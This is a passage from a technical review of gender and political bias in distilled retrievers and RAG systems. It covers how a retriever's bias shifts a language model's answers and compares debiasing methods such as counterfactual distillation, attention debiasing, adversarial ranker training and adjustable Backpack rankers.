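In the general theory, the error passed on by matching depends on how badly the teacher distorts the whole pattern it is trying to learn. With residuals, it depends on how badly the teacher distorts what is left over, including the part of the pattern the student can't represent. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that for some problems, a matching student's error stays above a fixed level however much labelled data there is, while the residual method's error falls towards zero at the fastest rate any method could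 achieve. In one case the theorem covers, eight times as much data cuts the bound on the squared error to about a quarter.

The proof of this separation requires strong assumptions. Teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and penalises complicated ones. The teacher's penalty is fixed and too strong, but the developer can tune the student's. The student must be able to represent the true pattern, which a small bi-encoder probably can't do for relevance. The labels may contain random noise but no systematic error. For the repeated steps to converge, the teacher's estimates must also respond to the student's errors in a reasonably orderly way.

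In simulations, the predicted difference also appeared with small neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Yamamoto and Wainwright then tested the method on about 13,000 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They trained the teachers on clean pictures and tested the students on pictures pixelated or distorted to five degrees of severity. They made the teachers biased by giving them very small first layers, with 4 or 16 units. They repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data.

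Matching the teacher worked slightly better under mild distortion, but the residual method did better under stronger distortion. For one of the two types of distortion, that advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher. The residual method therefore seems most useful when the teacher is poor and the new data differ from the training data. With a good teacher and familiar data, it might slightly reduce accuracy.

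"Bias" in this work means systematic prediction error of any kind, and none of the tests involved retrieval or social groups. A gender bonus might not behave like the cautious teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher added 0.1 for every passage about a man, whatever it was trained to predict. The process would stop when the teacher estimated the student's error as zero, and at that point the student would score those passages 0.1 too low, a bias of the same size in the opposite direction. Retraining the teacher on the errors might remove such a bonus, but this would need testing.

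The method also needs trustworthy labels, because it measures the student's errors against them. If the labels favour men, the corrections will teach the student to favour men too. For score distillation, a developer could use MS MARCO's incomplete labels, but would have to retrain a cross-encoder in every round. Attention distillation is harder, because without relevance labels developers can't compute the errors that the teacher is supposed to predict.

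## Does a biased retriever change the answers that a language model gives?

Users of a RAG system often read only the final answer, so a retriever's bias matters most when it changes what the language model writes. In *Eliciting Bias in Question Answering Models through Ambiguity*, Mao, Raman and colleagues (2021) found that systems that search a large collection amplified biases more than those that work from a supplied text. They suggested that a retriever's bias shows more when the retriever has more documents to choose from. Kim and colleagues directly tested how a retriever's bias affects the model's answers by changing that bias while keeping the language model and the documents the same.

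### Questions with two right answers

The test required questions with more than one correct answer. For gender, Kim and colleagues used 145 questions that could be answered with either a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete?" For politics, they used 200 questions with one liberal and one conservative answer, on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage.

They scored documents and answers on the same scale, adapted from rank bias. A document or answer about a woman counts as 1, one about a man as −1, and one about both or neither as 0. The bias is the average score over all questions. If every answer names one person and 75% of those people are men, the bias is −0.5. For politics, 1 stands for conservative and −1 for liberal.

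GPT-4o-mini classified the documents. Its labels for political documents (left, centre or right) matched those of human annotators 60% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the political scores for retrievers are fairly uncertain.

The retriever was GTE-base, a bi-encoder with 109 million parameters. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on separate questions, treating documents about women or with conservative views as correct and documents about men or with liberal views as wrong. They made 60 versions for gender and 60 for politics by varying the training settings and how much of the model the training changed. For each kind of bias, they picked 20 versions that covered the full range of bias and connected them to six language models with 7 to 405 billion parameters. The language model received only the top-ranked document.

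### How answer bias follows retriever bias

For each language model, the answer bias rose along a roughly straight line as the retriever's bias rose. Kim and colleagues describe this as

answer bias = sensitivity × retriever bias + language model bias + noise

The language model bias is the score of the model's answers when it has no document. The sensitivity is the slope of the line, so a sensitivity of 1 means any change in the retriever's bias changes the bias of the answers by the same amount.

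For example, Llama 8B's answers had a gender bias of −0.62 with the original retriever, whose bias was −0.25. The fitted line reached zero answer bias at a retriever bias of 0.38. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.62/0.63, or about 0.98. If the retriever's bias went from −0.25 to −0.35, the answer bias should go from −0.62 to about −0.72. If every answer names one person, the share of men among the answers would rise from 81% to 86%.

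The rest of the formula predicts less well. Llama 8B scored −0.52 without documents, so the formula without noise gives 0.98 × (−0.25) − 0.52 = −0.77, and the noise term has to account for the difference of 0.15 from the measured score. For politics, the same calculation gives −1.11, which is below the lowest possible score. Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents. Another reason may be that a model relies less on its memory when it has a document to read, so its own bias has less effect. The slope helps predict how answers change when the retriever changes, but the formula can't predict the bias of a new system from the biases of its parts.

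The table gives the results for all six models. The original retriever had a political bias of −0.43. "Balancing retriever" means the retriever bias at which the answers showed no bias.

| Model | Gender, no documents | Gender, with retrieval | Gender, balancing retriever | Politics, no documents | Politics, with retrieval | Politics, balancing retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
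| Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |

Adding retrieval made Llama 8B's answers lean further towards men, but the change amounts to about seven of the 145 answers switching from a woman to a man, so it could be due to chance. The other models' gender scores moved by 0.07 or less. Retrieval affected political leaning much more. It cut the liberal skew of the Llama and Mistral models by about 0.3 to 0.4, but made Gemma 9B somewhat more liberal.

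The two-point calculation gives a sensitivity of about 0.8 to 1.1 for gender in all six models. For politics, it ranges from about 0.1 for Gemma 27B to 1.0 for Llama 405B. For example, when a fine-tuned retriever supplied a Republican text for a question about government's role in the transition to renewable energy, Llama 8B chose the free-market answer, but Gemma 9B still chose government investment. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are sensitive on gender because their developers trained them to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the genders of the famous people they name.

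### Correcting the answers with a reverse-biased retriever

A neutral retriever would still have produced biased answers. For gender, Llama 8B's line puts the answer bias at about −0.37 when the retriever bias is zero. To balance the answers, the retriever had to lean towards women for every model, and towards conservative views for every model except Gemma 27B. When asked who led a movement for civil rights, Llama 405B named Martin Luther King Jr. when the original retriever supplied a text about him, and Rosa Parks when a fine-tuned retriever supplied a text about her.

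Reversing the bias had little effect on retrieval quality. On seven standard collections, the original retriever scored 0.526 for its first result (nDCG@1), while the balancing retrievers scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics. Kim and colleagues found that they could also balance the answers by strengthening the part of the query's embedding that points towards the word "female", but this lowered the quality score to 0.419 or less. Picking at random among the top three or eight documents had no noticeable effect, because most of those documents had the same bias.

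One objection to deliberately biasing a retriever is that the bias has to suit the language model, which developers often replace. Suppose a developer sets a retriever's political bias to 0.04, which balances Llama 405B's answers, and then switches to Mistral, which needs 0.53. Based on Mistral's line, its answers would score about −0.27, roughly half the skew it showed with the original retriever. No retriever in the study could balance the political answers of another model, Qwen 2 7B, because it had a strong bias of its own and the documents had little effect on its answers.

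The correction was more robust to changes in the documents. Kim and colleagues built two small collections with equal numbers of documents from each side, 352 for gender and 2,564 for politics, and varied the proportions. With small shifts away from an equal split, the retriever that had balanced Llama 405B's answers remained the best choice. Larger shifts moved the answers linearly, except with a retriever that they had trained far past the balancing point. They also tested different collections and found similar slopes. This is reasonable evidence that a correction still works after routine updates to the documents, although the small collections contained only documents that already ranked highly for the test questions.

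Reverse bias is also open to objection on principle. An equal split makes sense for questions chosen to have two equally good answers, but the retriever is biased on every other question too. Users who check the sources would see a list deliberately skewed towards one side. On political questions, many people would object to that even if the final answers were balanced.

Applying the same correction to every topic can also make bias worse in some of them. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a system questions to which a man and a woman were both right answers, so the correct option was "Both". The system favoured men in questions about actors and filmmakers and women in questions about human rights. Across five such topics, the gap averaged −0.0004, which looks fair, but its average size regardless of direction was 0.0175. A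 retriever that favoured women on every topic would reduce the gap for actors and widen it for human rights.

Park and colleagues instead adjusted the reranker, the model that reorders the retrieved documents, separately for each topic. They gave the language model one document at a time to see which person it chose, and trained the reranker to prefer documents that supported the disadvantaged group. Across nine topics, this reduced the average size of the gap by 51% on the test set for these questions and by 40% on a second dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. A single reranker for all topics did worse.

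Their results also qualify the straight-line relation. On eight of the nine topics in the first dataset, the retriever found the woman's article more often than the man's, yet the answers favoured men on four topics. The gaps averaged under two percentage points, so the direction of some may be due to chance. Still, a retriever's bias on one topic is a poor guide to the answers on that topic, even if changing the retriever shifts the answers predictably overall.

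### Several documents at once

Most RAG systems supply several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the relation to two, three and five documents by giving each position its own weight:

answer bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + language model bias + noise

Here Eₚ is the average bias of the documents in position p, and wₚ is the language model's sensitivity to that position. If w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.3, always putting a document about a woman first and one about a man second adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the answer bias.

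Zhao and colleagues controlled the bias exactly by sorting the documents by group and drawing from one group with a chosen probability at each position. With two documents, they tried six levels of bias in each position, for a total of 36 combinations. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 political questions and 220 questions about occupations. One of the occupation questions asked for an influential philosopher and offered Plato and Susanne Langer as choices.

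They fitted the weights on some combinations and used them to predict the others. For politics, the formula explained 90–99% of the variation in answer bias. For gender, it explained about 99% with two documents, but for Gemma this fell to 40% with five. Each document had less influence as the number of documents grew. Llama gave more weight to early documents, while Qwen gave more to later ones on gender. With five documents, some weights for gender were negative, which a simple sum of influences can't easily explain.

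A single retrieved document can bias a model's answers. On gender, Llama's answers scored −0.07 without documents and −0.80 with one document, the same as the retriever's score. With five documents, they scored −0.66. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the same model scored −0.52 without documents, but there it named a famous person, whereas here it chose between two names it was given. A model's bias without retrieval therefore also depends on how the question is asked.

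Refusals can also hide a bias. Without documents, Mistral refused to answer any of the gender questions and so scored a perfect 0. With one document, it refused fewer than 1% of them and scored −0.78. The score changed because the model started answering, but a developer who compared only the two scores would conclude that retrieval had made a fair model biased.

### Choosing documents to balance the answers

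Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, uses the fitted weights to select documents. It takes the 20 most relevant documents for each question and adds a bonus or penalty to each relevance score, depending on the document's group and the weight of its position. For example, if a text about a man scores 0.85 and one about a woman scores 0.82, an adjustment of 0.02 in favour of women changes the scores to 0.83 and 0.84, so the text about a woman moves ahead. If the man's text had started at 0.90, it would have stayed ahead. FARO tries 81 sizes of adjustment and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted answer bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

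The table shows the answer bias measured with five documents. A relevance of 1 means the selected documents were the five most relevant of the 20, and 0 means they were the five least relevant.

| Model | Gender, before | Gender, after | Relevance | Politics, before | Politics, after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Gemma | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
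| Mistral | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.91 | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.88 |

The measured bias was within the target range in 17 of 24 cases, which covered four models, two kinds of bias and three numbers of documents. Gemma accounted for four of the seven failures. This may be partly because it refused to answer more than half of the gender questions when it had five documents.

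Selection is easier to adjust than a fine-tuned retriever, since a developer who changes the language model only has to estimate new weights. But someone has to label every candidate document by group, and the method balances the average over all questions, so it could leave opposite skews on different topics that cancel out in the average. The questions also had no wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the less relevant documents would make ordinary answers worse.

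### Balanced documents and unbalanced answers

A language model's answer can be unbalanced even when the documents it is given are balanced. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,907 questions, each with three news articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They broke the articles into about 71,400 facts. Around 5,200 of these appeared in only one outlet's article and could sway a reader, for example by bringing up a candidate's past scandal.

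The models repeated slanted facts from some sides more than from others. Larger and newer models were no less biased, though the side they favoured changed between generations. Four methods for reducing the bias worked mainly by shortening the answers, which removed useful facts along with slanted ones. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, so small differences between sides are uncertain. Even so, the language model's own selection from whatever it receives limits what correcting the retriever can achieve.

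Retrieval can also reduce social bias, according to *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026), which compared bias before and after retrieval from two general text collections. The paper also reports that step-by-step reasoning can increase social bias. The reduction from retrieval fits the political results of Kim and colleagues, where documents moved strongly liberal models towards the centre.

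### Does rewriting the question help?

Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces four surface preferences in retrievers: for short documents, exact word matches, early answers and repeated names. They tested six retrievers on Fayyaz and colleagues' paired documents, with 200 pairs for each preference.

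Simple rewriting seemed to work best. It lowered the average t, which measures how consistently a retriever prefers one version of a document, from 8.72 to 4.02. In HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the retriever searches for similar ones. This method lowered the average t only to 6.95.

However, t also falls when the score differences vary more. If a retriever scores short documents 0.05 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 7.1 for 200 pairs. Doubling the standard deviation halves t, even if short documents still score 0.05 higher on average.

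Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly the scores correlated with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with the answer's position more than quadrupled from a low 0.11, and the correlation with repetition more than doubled. They conclude that rewriting mostly added noise, which hid these two preferences. This explanation is probably incomplete, because noise alone should have weakened the correlations too, but the retrievers clearly still responded to position and repetition.

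The hardest test, in which a decoy combines several of these features, supports their doubts. With simple rewriting, the retriever CoCoDR chose the document with the answer in 3.6% of cases, up from 2.0%, and with HyDE it did so in 20%. A version of HyDE whose language model had first trained on the source document reached 26%, but that training would be impractical for a large collection.

None of these tests covered social bias or the final answers. HyDE could plausibly make gender bias worse. If asked for a famous scientist, a language model may well write its imaginary passage about Einstein. The retriever would then look for similar passages, so the language model's bias would enter the search before the retriever ranked anything.

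### What this means for a distilled retriever

The straight-line relation gives a simple estimate of how a student's extra bias would affect the answers:

change in answer bias = sensitivity × (student's bias − teacher's bias)

In the invented cut-off example above, passages about men made up 63% of the teacher's results and 67% of the student's, which are biases of −0.26 and −0.34 on the scale used here. With Llama 8B's sensitivity of 0.98 for gender, the student's results would make the answers lean about 0.08 further towards men, or four percentage points. With a sensitivity of 0.1, like Gemma 27B's for politics, the same difference between retrievers would hardly change the answers.

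This estimate assumes that the student's documents are otherwise as relevant as the teacher's. A student usually retrieves less relevant documents, and a language model may then rely more on what it learned in training and on its own bias. The answers could therefore change even if the two retrievers had identical bias scores.

In attention distillation, the reader that teaches the retriever often also writes the answers. Kim and colleagues found that the retriever usually has to be biased in the opposite direction from the language model for the answers to be balanced, but a retriever that learns from the reader's attention is more likely to be biased in the same direction as the reader. If the retriever picked up a bias of −0.2 from a reader with a sensitivity of 0.9, the answers would score 0.18 lower than with a neutral retriever.

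No known study has tested the whole chain, from a biased teacher through a distilled retriever to a language model's answers. Kim and colleagues changed their retrievers' bias by fine-tuning on chosen documents, not by distillation. Their questions are public, so researchers could ask the same language model each question three times, using documents retrieved by a teacher, a distilled student and an undistilled student. Comparing the answers would show how much of any extra bias reaches the user.

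## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce a distilled retriever's bias by changing the teacher's outputs, the teacher's attention, the student's training or the finished model. Researchers have tested methods for each, but the distillation methods come from work on language models and image classifiers, and the search methods come from work on rankers trained on human labels. Advice about distilled retrievers therefore has to combine the two.

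### Correcting the teacher's probabilities

The most direct remedy is to correct the teacher's outputs before the student copies them. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala et al., 2022) does this for language models that continue a text, based on the idea that a fair model should continue "She works as a" and "He works as a" in similar ways.

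One method swaps the gendered words in each training text ("mother" becomes "father"), runs the teacher on both versions, and combines the two sets of probabilities into one target. If the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.4 after "She works as a" and 0.1 after "He works as a", averaging gives a target of 0.25 in both cases. Taking the larger probability for each word, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, gave the most consistent results.

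The student also learns from the text itself, which may contain the same stereotypes. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried adding the swapped texts to the training data as well.

The teacher was a 12-layer version of GPT-2 and the student had six layers. The models continued 10,195 sentence openings about professions, in 18 groups. For each group, the researchers counted the continuations that leaned male and those that leaned female, and divided the smaller number by the larger, so a score of 1 means equal numbers.

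| Model | Average balance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 25.2 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 0.492 | 40.9 |
| Student, altered probabilities | 0.565 | 41.1 |
| Student, swapped texts added | 0.748 | 40.9 |
| Student, both changes | 0.901 | 41.7 |
| Ready-made distilled model, then trained on original and swapped texts | 0.869 | 41.6 |

Together, the two changes removed most of the imbalance and raised perplexity by only 2%. Swapping the texts reduced the imbalance more than altering the probabilities did. The last row shows that a developer can get nearly the same result by correcting the student after distillation, without changing the distillation itself.

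Other measures did not improve. With both changes, the student's embeddings linked men with careers, maths and science at least as strongly as before. All three association scores grew in size, from 0.31 to 0.53 in the test of careers and family. When a classifier used the student to predict people's professions from their biographies, the gap between men and women stayed at about 0.10. Deleting words like "he" and "she" from the biographies lowered that gap to 0.066.

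Given the embedding result, a retriever built on a language model that writes more fairly may not rank more fairly.

It might work better to apply the same idea to relevance scores, though nobody seems to have tried this on a retriever. The teacher would score each passage and a gender-swapped copy, and the student would learn to give both the average score. In the earlier example, the teacher gave 2 to the passage about a man and 1 to the equally good passage about a woman. If swapping the genders swapped the scores, both targets would be 1.5. This would double the number of passages the teacher has to score, and it makes no sense for passages about real people, since a biography of Einstein with female pronouns is false. Even in ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues found errors in 22 of 500 swapped sentences.

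Delobelle and Berendt's *Fair Distillation* (2022) uses a simpler rule that needs no swapped texts. Whenever the teacher predicts a missing word, the rule replaces the probabilities of "he" and "she" with their mean. If the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the student learns 0.4 for each.

The results are mixed. One measure compares how much a job title raises the probability of "he" with how much it raises the probability of "she", so a score of zero means no stereotype.

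| Model | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary distilled model | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Distilled with the rule | −0.16 | 1.14 |

In English, ordinary distillation had already removed most of the bias on this measure. In Dutch, the student trained with the rule was as biased as the teacher. Delobelle and Berendt explain that the measure subtracts a model's general preference for "he", which is the part their rule corrects. That preference did shrink in Dutch, where the teacher ranked the female pronoun above the male one for only one profession and the student trained with the rule did so for 15.

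The Dutch student was at most one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary distilled model, but the English student was 7.3 points less accurate than DistilBERT on film reviews (85.5% against 92.8%). The rule may not have caused this gap, because the English student started from random weights and was trained on different texts, while DistilBERT started from a copy of BERT's layers.

### Correcting the attention

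A developer might want to correct a reader's attention before training a retriever to copy it. *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention* (Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues, 2022) reports that in BERT, "doctor" attends more to "he" than to "she", while "nurse" does the opposite.

The AttenD method appends a short list such as "he, she" to each training sentence, then trains the model so that every word in the sentence gives equal attention to each word on the list. The model is also trained to copy the original BERT's attention among the sentence's own words, which preserves most of what it learned in pretraining. This is also attention distillation, but over words instead of documents.

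A model trained this way could learn to spread its attention evenly over any second text. To prevent this, Gaci and colleagues appended random words in 80% of the training steps and had the model copy the original attention for those words too. Accuracy on one task that compares two sentences was 70% with this safeguard and 58% without it. A cross-encoder also reads two texts together, so it would probably need the same safeguard.

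One test of AttenD measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, with 50% as the ideal. AttenD lowered BERT's rate from 60.5% to 54.6%, and DistilBERT's from 56.8% to 51.3%. For gender alone, though, DistilBERT's rate fell from 54.6% to 46.6%, which is slightly closer to 50% but means the model now favours the counterpart sentences. For physical appearance, which AttenD did not target, DistilBERT's rate rose from 55.6% to 63.5%.

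AttenD also made a hate-speech detector perform more evenly across groups. The standard deviation between groups fell from 0.119 to 0.085, with no loss of accuracy. The results are less reliable on a test of unfounded conclusions, such as inferring "The man owns a van" from "The driver owns a van". In the paper's main results on gender, the debiased model assigns the correct answer an average probability of 66%, but the appendix lists 1.3% for what seems to be the same test.

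The cost was small. On seven general language tasks, accuracy fell by at most about one point.

*Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a different method, READ, which doesn't require anyone to name the groups or the bias. READ trains two versions of a model together, which share most of their weights but have separate attention. One version can learn shortcuts, and the main version learns what the shortcuts don't explain.

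During training, READ multiplies the two versions' predictions and rescales the result. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the combined prediction should give the right one a probability of 0.9. If the biased version gives it 0.8, the main version only has to give it 0.69. If the biased version gives it 0.2, the main version has to give it 0.97. The main version therefore learns most from examples on which the shortcut fails. READ also blends the two versions' attention, with a weight of 0.9 on the main version's. After training, developers use only the main version.

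| Task | Ordinary data, BERT | Ordinary data, READ | Shortcut removed, BERT | Shortcut removed, READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.8 | 79.6 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Does the evidence support a claim? | 87.0 | 79.2 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 88.4 | 84.5 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

READ helped where the shortcut failed, but it lowered scores on ordinary data by four to eight points. Much of this data lets a model treat two texts as related because they share words, a shortcut that also matters in search. BERT gave slightly more attention to the words two questions shared than to the words that differed. READ reversed this, so it might reduce a ranker's preference for exact word matches. But shared words are often a real sign of relevance in search, so the loss on ordinary queries could be larger.

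Neither paper tested a retriever, and READ's tests did not cover social bias. *EqualizeIR* (2025), by Cheng and Amiri, targets retrievers but deals with linguistic biases, not social ones.

AttenD equalises how much a sentence's words attend to "he" and "she", whereas the retriever copies the reader model's attention to whole passages. A reader model could therefore pass AttenD's test and still attend more to a passage about Einstein than to an equally good one about Curie.

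### Does a debiased teacher produce a debiased student?

All methods that correct a teacher rely on the student inheriting the correction. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, found that it often doesn't. They distilled teachers trained to do well on every group, including groups for which the usual shortcut gives the wrong answer. On a language task, the teacher's accuracy on its worst group was 78.8%, but the student's was 46.2% after ordinary distillation.

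That drop probably exaggerates the problem, because the student was apparently bad at the whole task, not just for one group. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) lists the same 46.2% and gives the student an average accuracy of only 57.5%. The student was a DistilBERT model, and DistilBERT scores 82.2% on the same task in the results that Delobelle and Berendt quote.

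Results on two other datasets are more informative. The task in the first is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Most blond people in the pictures are women, and blond men make up only 0.9% of the training set, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. The task in the second is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

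| Model | Hair, worst group | Hair, average | Comments, worst group | Comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.0 | 92.7 | 76.7 | 86.1 |
| Student without a teacher | 44.1 | 95.9 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Student without a teacher, trained on its worst group | 86.4 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 82.2 |
| Distilled, half the weight on labels | 62.0 | 95.6 | 69.1 | 87.5 |
| Distilled, teacher only | 84.4 | 93.7 | 74.0 | 85.0 |
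| Lee and Lee's method | 89.5 | 92.8 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| Tiwari and colleagues' method | 89.6 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 84.4 |

Learning only from a debiased teacher raised the student's worst-group accuracy on the hair task from 44% to 84%. When half of the weight was on the labels, accuracy reached only 62%, because the student relearned the shortcut from them. Labels from skewed data can dilute a fair teacher's influence, just as correct labels can dilute a biased teacher's, as described earlier.

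Lee and Lee copy the teacher's final layer into the student and freeze it. They then train the student's other layers to reproduce the teacher's inputs to that layer. They give extra weight to examples that a separate, ordinary model gets wrong, because the shortcut tends to fail on those. On bird images, the extra weight alone added more than 16 points to worst-group accuracy.

Tiwari and colleagues find such examples while the student is training. They attach a small classifier to one of the student's early layers, where shortcuts tend to appear first. If this classifier is wrong about an example, the example's weight in the distillation loss becomes

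weight = exp(β × mᵅ)

where m is the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities, and α and β are settings. With α = 1 and β = 2, a confident mistake with a gap of 0.8 gets a weight of 5.0, and a hesitant one with a gap of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.2. Most of the early mistakes are not from the worst group, so weighting by confidence helps to single out the examples that are.

Neither method needs group labels for the training data, but both need some labelled examples to choose settings. Both also reduce average accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues' student scored 2.7 points lower on hair colour and 6.6 points lower on comments than a model trained the ordinary way, without a teacher.

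A bi-encoder scores with a dot product, so it has no final classification layer to copy. If the teacher is also a bi-encoder, the closest equivalent may be to keep its document embeddings and train only a smaller model for the queries. This would preserve whatever fairness the document embeddings had. It wouldn't work with a cross-encoder teacher, which has no separate document embeddings.

Using a debiased teacher may not be worth the effort if developers can debias the student directly. When Cheng and colleagues debiased students with each of eight methods, including READ, adding a teacher debiased by the same method generally changed results on the harder text examples by no more than one point. Their most effective remedy, better training data, doesn't require a teacher.

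### Changing how the ranker trains

Three methods for rankers change the training directly. The best known is AdvBert, which Rekabsaz and colleagues proposed in the study that introduced the neutrality measure. It adds a second model, an adversary, that tries to tell from the ranker's internal numbers which gender a passage is about. The adversary learns to guess better, while the ranker learns to judge relevance and make the adversary fail. In simplified form, the ranker minimises

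relevance loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets how much weight fairness gets. If the ranker succeeds, its internal numbers contain little information about gender that the adversary can use. A stronger adversary might still find some.

For the query "how important is a governor?", an ordinary BERT ranker put a passage that calls the governor "he" in second place. AdvBert moved it to eighth and kept the other two top passages in the top three. Across that study's 215 queries, AdvBert significantly improved neutrality, and a suitable version of the model had no significant loss in ranking quality. Deleting gendered words from the queries and passages did not make the rankings more neutral. Deletion had helped in the biography test, so a remedy that works for a classifier may not work for a ranker.

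The lighter option is to choose different negatives, the passages used as wrong answers in training. Bigdeli and colleagues used strongly gendered passages as negatives and cut measured gender bias by about a quarter. Similarly, balancing where answers appear in the training documents worked well against position bias. Both changes would be easy to add to distillation, because developers already choose a candidate set. In score distillation, though, the teacher also scores the negatives. If it gives a gendered passage a high score, the student learns to rank that passage highly, so adding the passage to the candidate set could increase gender bias.

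Developers can also add a penalty for bias to the loss. Zerveas and colleagues (2022) did this with a term that rewards neutrality, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues have proposed penalties of their own. A simple version shows what such a penalty might do in distillation. Suppose the teacher scores passage A, about a man, one point above the equally good passage B, about a woman. Let d be the student's gap between them, and let the loss be

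(d − 1)² + μd²

The first term rewards the student for copying the teacher's gap, and the second penalises any gap. The loss is lowest at d = 1/(1 + μ), so the student's gap is 0.5 with μ = 1 and 0.2 with μ = 4. A larger μ shrinks the gap further but never removes it.

The penalty shrinks the gap by the same amount whether the teacher prefers A because of bias or because A is the better passage. Developers could avoid shrinking justified gaps by applying the penalty only to pairs with the same content, such as gender-swapped copies of one passage.

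### Changing the ranker after training

The methods so far fix the balance between fairness and accuracy during training. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) presents a ranker whose balance developers can adjust afterwards. It uses a Backpack language model, which stores several fixed vectors, called senses, for each word and adds them up using weights that depend on the context.

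To find the senses that carry gender, Afzali and colleagues compared word pairs such as "he" and "she", one sense at a time. If a sense's vectors for the two words point in nearly opposite directions, that sense separates the genders. Whenever the ranker scored a passage, they multiplied the two most gendered senses by a number λ, so that with λ = 0.5 those senses count half as much.

They trained the ranker on MS MARCO labels and tested it on the 1,765 gender-neutral queries from the 2020 audit. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduced the word-count version of rank bias in the top ten by 17%, from 0.064 to 0.053. BM25 scored 0.062 on the same measure. The same change lowered the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO's usual test queries from 0.334 to 0.325. A GPT-2 ranker of the same size did worse on those queries, at 0.316, but they did not include it in the gender bias comparison.

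The formula in the paper subtracts male words from female ones, so a positive score would mean a lean towards women. That order is probably a misprint, because the 2020 audit found that BM25 leans towards men on these queries.

Halving the two senses removed only a sixth of the measured bias. Other senses may also encode gender, and rank bias includes the skew of the collection, which adjusting a word's senses cannot remove.

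This design gives developers more control than steering an ordinary retriever, where the same attention heads encode both gender and relevance. Developers could also set λ before using the ranker as a teacher. But the student would still learn from the ranker's scores through ordinary distillation, and the experiments with debiased teachers suggest that it might keep only part of the correction.

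### Choosing a remedy for a distilled retriever

None of the tests described in this section involved a retriever trained on a teacher's scores or attention. The steering experiments come closest, because most of the retrievers in that study build on distilled language models. The reverse-biased retrievers and FARO correct a system's answers and don't depend on how the retriever was made, but they leave the retriever's bias in place or add a new one.

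Most methods require the developer to specify which groups matter. AttenD, the Backpack ranker and both methods for correcting the teacher's probabilities start from short lists of gendered words. Such lists are easy to write for gender, with words like "he" and "she", but much harder for race or religion. When Gupta and colleagues extended their method to race, it helped less than it had for gender. READ needs no such list, but a developer can't choose which bias it removes.

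The choice of measure can also make a method look better than it is. AttenD raised its paper's own measure of fair attention from 82% to 94%, but that measure is a correlation, which would be perfect even if every word gave "he" exactly twice as much attention as "she". The tests of AdvBert and the Backpack ranker count gendered words in the results, so a ranker can do well by preferring passages without such words. It could still score the male version of a document above the female one, and neither test would detect this because neither used paired documents.

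For a distilled retriever, the candidate sets seem to be the most promising place to start. A developer could include both versions of gender-swapped passages, give them the same target score, and put little weight on labels from skewed data. This combines parts of several methods that worked separately, and it needs no change to the teacher. It also acts on the scores that determine the ranking, rather than on a language model's probabilities or attention. It is an open question whether the fairness would carry over to passages about real people, which can't be swapped.

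| Method | What it changes | Tested on a ranker? | Group information needed | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities and training texts | No | Gendered word pairs | Balance of generated text rose from 0.49 to 0.90 | Perplexity up 2%; embeddings no fairer |
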